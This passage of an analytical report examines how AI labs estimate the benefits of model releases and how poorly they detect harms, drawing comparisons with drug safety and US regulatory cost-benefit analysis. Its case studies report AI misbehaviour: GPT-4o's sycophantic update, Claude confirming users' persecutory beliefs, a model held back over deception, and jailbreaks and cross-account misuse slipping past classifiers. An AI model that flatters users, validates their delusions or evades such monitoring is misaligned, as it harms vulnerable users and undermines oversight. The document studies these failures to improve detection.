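The gap is so large that some of it is very probably real. The exact total is much less certain, because a minority of users account for most of it. The median user would give up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that level, the total would be about $16 billion. But 12% of users refused even $500. The method counts each of them at $500, which contributes $60 to the average of $124.50. The estimate would be too low if these people value AI at far more than $500, and too high if some of them simply rejected the question because nobody was offering them real money.

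Earlier figures raise similar doubts. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes two of the same economists, who put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, against about $7 billion in US revenue. Yet in the team's small survey in December 2024, the median user would have given up AI for a month for 52 cents.

The survey can't separate value from dependence, either. A person who uses a chatbot compulsively might demand a high price to stop. A student whose classmates all use one might too, even if the whole class would prefer that nobody did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out effects on others, as well as possible addiction and loss of expertise.

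Blank and colleagues looked at behaviour instead, using browsing records from more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers estimated its effect using the time each household had spent in 2021 on websites that ChatGPT could replace. Households that had spent more time on those websites were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers found that adoption raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points and left time spent on productive tasks, such as job searches and study, unchanged.

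The researchers infer from this that ChatGPT made productive tasks at home 76% to 176% more efficient. The comparison with non-adopters improves on the labs' usage studies, but the efficiency figure comes from an economic model. The researchers could see how long people spent on a task but not what they achieved, and the time spent did not fall. The data also exclude phones. The study supports the claim that free chatbots bring people benefits that payment records don't capture, but it does not establish how large those benefits are.

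### Which benefits the records overstate

Recorded benefits are therefore sometimes too high and sometimes too low, depending on the use and on which record the lab consults.

| Use | Usual record | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code written, hours that users say they saved | Too high, perhaps several times over |
| Everyday questions from free users | Revenue | Too low |
| Scientific research | Number of users, selected successes | Too high for routine work, too low for rare discoveries |
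| Emotional conversation | Time spent, ratings | Probably too high for some heavy users |

In science, usage is a poor guide to value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) covers a study of 207,049 research sessions on Claude. Data analysis was the most common activity, at about a third of sessions, but scientists in an accompanying survey thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. A session that produces one good idea could be worth more than thousands of routine analyses, but a usage count weights every session equally.

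Emotional conversation is one of the few uses where a lab has tried to measure users' well-being directly. OpenAI found that its voice mode had mixed effects on well-being. It also found that a small group of heavy users accounted for much of the emotional use, so platform-wide averages could hide the effects on them.

These errors change b, which the first section defined as the share of the true benefit that a lab records. If a lab counts gross gains and records 300 units of benefit when the release adds 100, b is 3. With a harm detection rate of 0.1, a release could then do almost thirty times as much harm as good and still appear beneficial. A lab that judged free chatbots by consumer revenue alone would understate their benefit. Using the figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, b would be about 0.08, and with the same harm detection rate, the lab could reject a release that did more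 good than harm. Labs are more likely to overstate benefits, because most launch announcements cite gross counts and satisfied customers, and few labs would leave free users out of the case for a release.

A release decision also requires an estimate of what one new model adds, and the evidence on that is the most limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to give up every AI tool at once. Their respondents used 2.6 products on average, so losing just one would probably have mattered much less to them. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* raises the estimated surplus to $183 billion for July 2026, but the increase since March came from new users. The average value per user fell slightly, even though labs released stronger models during that time. This doesn't show that the newer models added nothing, because new users may care less about AI than early ones.

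He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of three model releases on programmers' output and could not. When they added an invented August 2025 release as a check, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A lab could do better with an A/B test, giving the old model to one random group of users and the new model to another. It would have to track the work both groups finish, and preferably what comes of it, because clicks and ratings only measure use and satisfaction.

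## How well labs detect harms

The worked example in the first section assumed that a developer's records capture 10% of the harm from a release. Nobody has measured that rate for an AI model. Labs look for harm in several ways, and the strengths and gaps of these methods suggest where the rate is fairly high and where it is close to zero.

### Methods before and after release

| Method | Harms it finds best | Harms it tends to miss |
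|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Faults that the lab has written a test for | Rare faults, and effects that build up over months |
| Red teams (people who try to make a model misbehave) | Ways around safeguards | Harm to ordinary users who aren't trying to break anything |
| Classifiers on traffic (programs that flag suspicious requests and replies) | Known kinds of misuse within one conversation | New kinds, and misuse split between accounts |
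| User reports and ratings | Obvious errors and offensive replies | Harm to non-users, and errors that users like |
| Threat investigations | Organised hacking and fraud on the lab's own platform | Misuse of other companies' models |
| Incident databases | Events that reached the press | Harms with no date, victim or headline |
| Lawsuits | Grave harm to someone who can sue | Small losses, and losses that nobody links to a model |

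A model can pass every test and still do a lot of harm after release. If it misbehaves in about 3 of every 10,000 conversations, there is a 5% chance that 10,000 test conversations will contain no failures (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). A lab that finds no failures in a test of that size can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that could mean up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to 1,000 a day, the lab would need about three million test conversations without a failure.

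The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Labs often choose difficult cases instead, because these reveal more faults. OpenAI does this for conversations about mental health, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) cautions that the error rates from these tests do not represent average traffic.

Outside red teams can find faults that a lab's own staff miss. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. He doubts that even the institute comes close to finding them all.

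After release, classifiers can check far more conversations than people could read. A more sensitive classifier catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The lab hears about false alarms when users appeal. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and reversed about 1,700 bans. It also retrained the biology filter on its Fable 5 model to flag far fewer harmless requests. But nobody appeals when a filter misses a harmful request, so the lab has no similar count of misses.

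Automatic detection works best on material that someone has already identified. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child-exploitation material. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new material. The second number may be lower because new material is rarer or because the classifier misses much of it.

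Labs can detect some misuse only by looking across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. A lab can connect the two only if it has kept the first, but many business customers had come to expect labs not to keep any of their conversations.

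According to rud.is, Anthropic had seen criminals use stolen accounts to attack the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic therefore began to require 30 days of data retention with Fable 5. As of November 2026, it lists Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 among the models that need safeguards of this kind.

Customers in regulated industries objected, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems that leave the data with the customer. OpenAI's system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring that sends its flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. This protects privacy, but if customers don't share the results, Anthropic will know less about misuse when it decides on its next release.

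Threat investigators try to establish what the model contributed, which a classifier can't do. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. The cases are good evidence of what attackers do with Claude, but not of how common such attacks are, because investigators can only study the cases they notice.

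Incident databases depend on other people noticing harms. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and label press articles. One of its entries, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about Anthropic publishing a Risk Report. Counting such entries measures press coverage of AI at least as much as harm. Lawsuits let a court examine one case in great detail but reveal little about how many similar cases exist.

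A lab can overlook break-ins by its own models. Anthropic found the three incidents it reported in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and Mowshowitz points out that it began the review only after OpenAI's troubles became known. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure to detect a harm involved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company made the update, what it knew before launch and why it went ahead.

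The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
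| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process, although OpenAI had discussed the risk |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but decided to trust the users who had tried it. It began the launch on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

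A larger A/B test would not have helped, because more users would only have made the same measurements more precise. The test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all of them. OpenAI had also rewarded the model partly for getting thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings to check the result, so the test shared a weakness with the training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

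Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the staff who had used the model. That seems right in this case, though a lab that cancelled every update someone disliked would release very little. A vague impression is weak grounds for cancelling an update, but it is a good reason to spend another week investigating, and a week's delay would have done OpenAI little harm.

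OpenAI then changed its process. It promised to treat sycophancy, deception, hallucination and other faults of behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even without exact measurements and even if the A/B test looks good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models before launch;
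- announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

OpenAI's 2026 decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over deception is consistent with the first promise. But that promise has no threshold, so someone at OpenAI still has to decide how much sycophancy is too much.

The company caught this fault within days because it was conspicuous and affected a very large number of people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months with good ratings.

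### ChatGPT users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap between these groups. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

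These figures are rough because false alarms can outnumber correct flags when real cases are rare, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the lab would report more than twice the true number. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in ten thousand, the total would be about 730, close to the true 700. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

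Even exact figures would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. Some people in any large population have these conditions, and some of them use chatbots. A person may also turn to ChatGPT because they are distressed, and get useful help. If users trusted ChatGPT more and confided in it more often, OpenAI's figures would rise without anyone becoming more unwell. The figures could also fall because some people had become too ill to use ChatGPT and dropped out of the weekly count.

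To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to know what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and 10,000 of them would develop a certain condition this year anyway. If the model raises the risk by 10%, there will be 11,000 cases. The 1,000 extra cases look like all the others, and the chance that the model caused any particular one is 1 in 11.

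If the lab knew the normal number was exactly 10,000, it would notice the extra cases, because chance would usually move the total by only about 100. But nobody knows to within 10% how common most mental-health conditions would otherwise be among a chatbot's users. Those users differ from the general population, and the rate may be changing for other reasons.

OpenAI has better evidence about how its models reply than about what happens to users. It compared replies from an updated GPT-5 with those from earlier models in conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar conditions.

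| Evidence | Compared with | Fall in unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |
| Estimate from real traffic | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% |
| Automated test on difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 model | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) |

All the comparisons point to an improvement, but its size depends heavily on the method, because they use different baselines and conversations. Clinicians judging the same reply agreed only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI did not yet have the automated test when it released a model that later failed 73% of it.

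OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. This should help it catch bad replies earlier, but it would still need to follow users over time to learn whether fewer of them end up ill when replies improve.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has looked for a more diffuse harm in its own traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the model might disempower users. It defines this as leading users to form false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

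One Claude model first removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The researchers then grouped similar cases and had a model summarise each group, so that they could study patterns without reading private conversations. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users appeared to send unchanged.

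| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 of them. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A lab that looked only at the overall rate could miss a serious problem among people seeking personal advice.

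The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because they could see only one conversation at a time. The count would not include a user who sent a message, regretted it and never told Claude, or one who still held a false belief without showing it. The first filtering step also lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations. But the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless conversations, and even a conversation with the potential for harm may not lead to any. For example, someone who asks Claude to draft a difficult message may be happy with it a year later.

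User ratings were a poor guide to these harms. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Those signs often included regret, so ratings reflected the harm mainly when users had already recognised it.

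This matters for training as well as detection, because labs use human preferences to decide which answers to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means the scores did little to discourage disempowering replies.

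The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise could also reflect a change in who rates conversations, or users growing more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers couldn't separate these possible causes. They had to use rated conversations for this part of the study because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time, which makes slow trends hard to study.

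### Eleven months without biology filters

Detection can also fail because it is switched off. Anthropic first deployed its filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a low-skilled person seeking a known weapon.

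The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic's records for these platforms therefore contained no warnings, just as they would have if nobody had asked a dangerous question. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic did not consider the platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

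This is fairly good evidence that no contractor got extended help with a weapon, because such help would probably take many exchanges and give the search many chances to flag something. It is weaker evidence about a single well-disguised question, which Sonnet 5 might also have missed. Anthropic could only check because it had the transcripts.

When it disclosed the gap in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were other similar problems it didn't know about. It also raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. A lab could look for such gaps by regularly sending harmless test requests that its filters should flag, through every route people use to reach its models. If a request wasn't flagged, the lab would know within a day that something was wrong.

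### What drug safety suggests about the detection rate

Drug regulators have long relied on doctors and other health workers to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

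At the median, 94% of side effects go unreported, so each report stands for about 17 side effects (1/0.06). If 82% go unreported, each report stands for about six, and if 98% do, it stands for 50. A regulator that multiplied its reports by 17 could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The median detection rate is 6%, lower than the 10% in the worked example of the first section's model.

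Most serious drug reactions also go unreported. In general practice, five of the ten studies found somewhat better reporting for serious reactions, with a median of 80% unreported rather than 95%. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 cases over six years.

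Doctors have training, an official place to send reports and, usually, a record of what each patient took. People who suffer harm from a chatbot seldom have any of these. But AI labs can search the conversations, so their detection rate may be higher than 6% for misuse that leaves traces in a transcript. It may be much lower for effects that appear elsewhere in a person's life.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how a very large harm can stay hidden even when people notice every case. Merck sold the drug for more than five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Berman (2021) points out that heart disease is a leading cause of death in the United States, so a heart attack is harder to connect with one drug than a rare event would be.

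HealthDay (2005) quotes David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, as saying that a man aged 65 to 74 has a one in 50 chance of a heart attack in a given year. A doctor with 100 such patients would expect two heart attacks a year. If all of them took a drug that raised the risk by half, which was Graham's estimate for low-dose Vioxx, the doctor would expect three and could not recognise the third as a side effect. Among a million such patients, though, the drug would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks a year.

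Graham's team found the effect by comparing groups in the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The patients included 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took a rival painkiller, Celebrex. Merck withdrew the drug after its own data showed nearly double the risk, as the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported.

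The total harm remained uncertain even then. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham told the Senate that his study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Using the risks from two Merck trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000. His superior at the FDA disputed his figures. The estimates differed by a factor of five even though they concerned a single drug with one well-defined side effect, good records and randomised trials.

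### Remedies, and where open weights defeat them

The most useful thing labs could borrow from medicine is a control group, meaning similar people who don't get the product. Labs already form such groups for A/B tests. After six months, they could ask people in both groups how well they sleep, whether they see friends and whether they regret advice they followed. The forum post on *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* links to a broadly similar randomised study, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined the psychological and social effects of chatbot use.

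A holdout is a control group of randomly chosen users who stay on the old model after everyone else has moved to the new one. The rarer the harm, the larger the holdout must be. Suppose 5% of users normally become seriously lonely in a year, and a new model raises that to 5.5%. A lab would need about 31,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a condition that normally affects one user in 10,000, detecting the same relative increase of 10% would require about 16 million people in each group.

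Large labs have enough users for either study to detect even quite small increases in common harms. Getting data on outcomes is harder. Kaiser Permanente had records of both what its patients took and what happened to them, but a lab only has records of how people use its chatbot, and the records of who falls ill are held by hospitals. People in a holdout can also switch to a rival's chatbot, which makes the measured difference between the groups smaller than the model's true effect.

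Registries could bring the two kinds of information together. In medicine, a registry is a list of people with a certain illness or treatment whom researchers follow over time. Psychiatric clinics could ask new patients about their chatbot use and compare their answers with those of similar people who are well. If 12% of the patients and 8% of the others had been heavy users, that would be a reason to investigate. It would not prove that chatbots caused the illness, because people may use them more as they become ill. A registry would therefore have to record whether the heavy use or the illness came first.

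Labs would still need individual reports even if they had better data. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many drug warnings still begin when a clinician decides that an event might matter, even where researchers can search electronic records. For chatbots, a therapist or teacher might be the first to notice a pattern that no lab has thought to test for, but they currently have no obvious place to report it.

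Outside researchers with access to a lab's data could ask questions that the lab has little reason to ask, and check the lab's own findings. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that others could apply them to other companies' chatbots, but they can do so only if those companies let them analyse real conversations, with suitable privacy protection.

Most of these remedies require the developer to control the model and keep records, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

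| Remedy | Model on the developer's servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with a control group | Possible with real users | Possible with volunteers, but they may not use the model as others do |
| Holdout | Possible | Fails, because anyone can download the new model |
| Registry of people harmed | Possible, and usage logs can confirm what people report | Possible, but people may not know which model they used |
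| Researcher access to conversations | Possible with the developer's consent | Fails for private copies, though hosting companies may have some records |
| Withdrawing the model if a study finds harm | Possible | Fails |

A trial of an open model's original version becomes less informative as people modify the model, because a version without safeguards could affect users quite differently. A developer that wants good evidence therefore has to collect most of it before publishing the weights, while it still runs the model on its own servers and can compare users with a control group.

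## How regulators treat effects they cannot quantify

Labs must decide on many releases before any control group or registry produces results. Government agencies have faced the same problem for decades. An agency that wants to limit air pollution can ask power companies what new equipment would cost, but counting the illnesses the equipment would prevent is much harder, because people who stay well never find out they were at risk.

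Delaying or withholding a model resembles a regulatory limit whose benefits are harder to estimate than its costs. A lab can estimate the lost sales and usage fairly easily, but not the harm it avoids. If agencies have found a fair way to weigh effects they cannot quantify, labs could use it too. Agencies have an easier task in one respect, because they don't lose revenue when they decide against a product.

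### Cost-benefit analysis under Circular A-4

US agencies weigh the effects of a proposed rule by following Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget.

When an agency considers a rule that would make factories filter their smoke, it first explains why it should act at all, for example because factories don't pay for the illnesses they cause. It then sets a baseline, which is its best forecast of what would happen without the rule. If half the factories would install filters anyway, the agency counts only the other half's filters as an effect of the rule. It also considers alternatives, such as a looser limit or a limit for large factories only, and estimates the benefits and costs of each, in money where it can.

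An agency must keep effects in its analysis even when it can't put a monetary value on them. It reports them in other units, such as cases of asthma, or describes them in words and explains how much they matter. If these effects could change the result, the agency should also carry out a break-even analysis, which means calculating how large or likely an unmeasured effect must be to change the decision.

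Many of these analyses depend on a price for reducing the risk of death. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains the calculation. If people will pay an average of $10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, then 100,000 people would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values more than ten times as high.

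Circular A-4 dates from 2003, but presidents have required cost-benefit analysis since 1981. Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst in the office that reviews regulations, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that early opponents believed it would always favour weaker rules. After economists got better at measuring benefits to health and the environment, he writes, people began to see it as a tool for stricter ones. The result of a cost-benefit analysis therefore depends heavily on which effects researchers have learned to measure.

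In November 2023, OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 version. The revision put more emphasis on who gains and who loses, and lowered the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future effects lose weight. The lower rate makes slow harms count for much more. A $1 billion harm 50 years from now counts as about $370 million at the revised rate of 2%, compared with $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%, the two rates in the 2003 version.

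*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that OMB's draft also warned how misleading it could be to rely on a seriously incomplete set of monetary values. OMB removed this stronger warning, though the final text still said that such a set could be an inadequate summary.

The revision of Circular A-4 lasted just over a year. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, argues that research since 2003 justifies an update. *Guidance Is Not Enough* raises the more basic concern that agencies face barriers to good practice whatever the guidance says.

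In October 2025, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations, issued a memo that changed how agencies may treat unmeasured effects when they repeal rules. *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* encourages agencies to count gains in private freedom, describing them in words if they can't quantify them. It also tells agencies to quantify effects where they can, and gives pesticide disposal as a case that requires numbers and the use of the American flag on wine labels as one that doesn't.

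Shapiro thinks the memo in effect instructs reviewers to ignore evidence that a repeal is costly. The text doesn't go that far, but it cuts the usual review from 90 days to 28 for most repeals, which leaves little time to find such evidence. Shapiro also says that presidents almost always got their way when an analysis conflicted with their preferences. The same could easily happen at a lab whose chief executive approves the analysis.

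### Break-even analysis for a release

Suppose delaying a release by three months would cost $300 million and give the lab time to work on a fault that might cause a $60 billion disaster. The lab doesn't know how likely the disaster is. But $300 million is 0.5% of $60 billion, so the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points.

This narrows the lab's question to whether a delay would remove enough risk. If the chance of harm is 2% without the delay, three months of work would have to bring it below 1.5%, removing more than a quarter of the risk. If the chance is only 0.3%, no delay would be worthwhile, because there is less than half a point to remove. Engineers may be able to judge whether they can remove a quarter of a risk even when they can't agree on its size.

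The cost of delay should be the loss to everyone, which may be smaller than the lab's lost sales if customers can buy something nearly as good from a rival. If that cost is $100 million, a reduction of about 0.17 points is enough.

Regulators have used break-even analysis for harms that are hard to count. In 2012, the US Department of Justice estimated that new standards against sexual abuse in prisons would cost about $470 million a year, but it didn't know how many people they would protect. It calculated that the benefits would equal the cost if the standards spared about 1,700 of the more than 200,000 people abused each year, or less than 1%. The department had to put a money value on each case, which many people find distasteful, but it didn't have to forecast how well the standards would work.

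The method is less decisive when the harm is spread across many users and its size is also unknown. A delay is justified if the number of users, times the average harm to each over the model's life, times the share of that harm the delay would prevent, is greater than the cost of the delay. With 100 million users and a cost of $300 million, the delay would have to prevent an average of more than $3 of harm per user.

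| Share of the harm that the delay prevents | Average harm per user at which the delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3 |
| 50% | $6 |
| 10% | $30 |
| 1% | $300 |

The lab now has to judge two unknown quantities, and intuition helps little with either. Ten minutes is worth $3 to someone who earns $18 an hour. A flattering chatbot might easily waste ten minutes of an average user's time, or it might save more time than it wastes, and the lab can't tell which from usage logs.

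Break-even analysis can still help the lab design a study. Suppose the lab fears that a model will make an extra 0.5% of its users, or 500,000 people, seriously lonely. If a delay could prevent all of these cases, it would be worthwhile as long as each case did more than $600 of harm, and most people would surely say a year of serious loneliness does more harm than that. The holdout described earlier could detect an increase of this size only after the release, but the lab would know in advance what size of effect should change its mind.

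### The dispute over putting a price on harm

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that officials tend to treat an effect without a price as if it were worth nothing, regardless of their instructions. For example, a minister who sees that a rule has costs of $200 million and benefits of $150 million, along with a paragraph about the nerve damage it would prevent, will remember the two numbers. Ackerman and Heinzerling also think that putting a price on harm misrepresents what is wrong with exposing people to danger without their consent, and that discounting makes harm to future generations count for almost nothing. They want officials to consider the evidence as a whole and decide openly on moral and political grounds.

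Sunstein, the critic of the strong precautionary principle, ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012. He argues that numbers help correct people's tendency to fear vivid risks and overlook dull ones. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he recommends break-even analysis when an agency cannot quantify an effect. This method works best when the agency knows a lower or upper bound for the effect, or can compare it with a similar one that already has a value. He accepts that agencies sometimes have neither a bound nor a comparison.

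In 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost about $206 million a year. It valued the bladder and lung cancers that the limit would prevent at $140–198 million a year, and listed other possible benefits, such as less heart disease and diabetes, without putting a dollar value on them. If those benefits were counted as zero, the limit would cost more than it was worth, but they needed to be worth only $8–66 million a year for it to break even. The EPA adopted the limit, and a new administration suspended it for some months and then confirmed it. Officials can evidently give weight to benefits they haven't priced, at least when the gap between costs and priced benefits is small and the diseases are familiar.

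Sunstein's method is harder to apply to AI's effects on judgement or friendship because these effects are less familiar. There is no accepted value for a small loss of independence, and no similar effect with a known price to compare it with.

### The EPA's 2026 change on air pollution

For decades, the EPA put a money value on the illnesses and deaths that cleaner air would prevent. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency announced on January 12, 2026, that it would stop pricing the benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. The announcement appeared in an analysis of new limits for gas turbines, but The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that the change will apply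 to all proposals from the agency's air office.

That headline goes further than the EPA does. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said that not putting a price on health effects isn't the same as not considering or valuing them, and the agency says it will resume pricing them once its models meet "rigorous" standards. But the EPA has dropped more than the price, as shown by comparing its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), which covers the proposed rule, with its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which covers the final one.

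| Item | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to industry | In dollars | In dollars |
| Pollution avoided | In tons | In tons |
| Deaths and illnesses from fine particles and ozone | A method for counting them | No figures |
| Value of the health benefits | In dollars | None |
| Chapter comparing costs with benefits | Yes | No |

The 2026 analysis also quotes the presidential order behind Circular A-4, which covers effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

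News reports disagree about whether the final rule is strict, largely because they use different baselines. The New York Times describes it as weakening limits, while Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* describes it as strengthening them slightly. Compared with the previous limits, the rule raises costs for some turbines and lowers them for others. It is clearly weaker than the 2024 proposal, which would have required a catalytic system to clean the exhaust of nearly all new turbines. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) requires this system for only one group, which Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* identifies as large turbines that run more than 45% of the time.

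The EPA says it made the change mainly because its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision. It also doubts the estimates for air that already meets national standards. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell (2026) says the change could address a long-standing complaint from business groups that the government relied too heavily on reductions in fine particles to justify limits on other pollutants, such as mercury.

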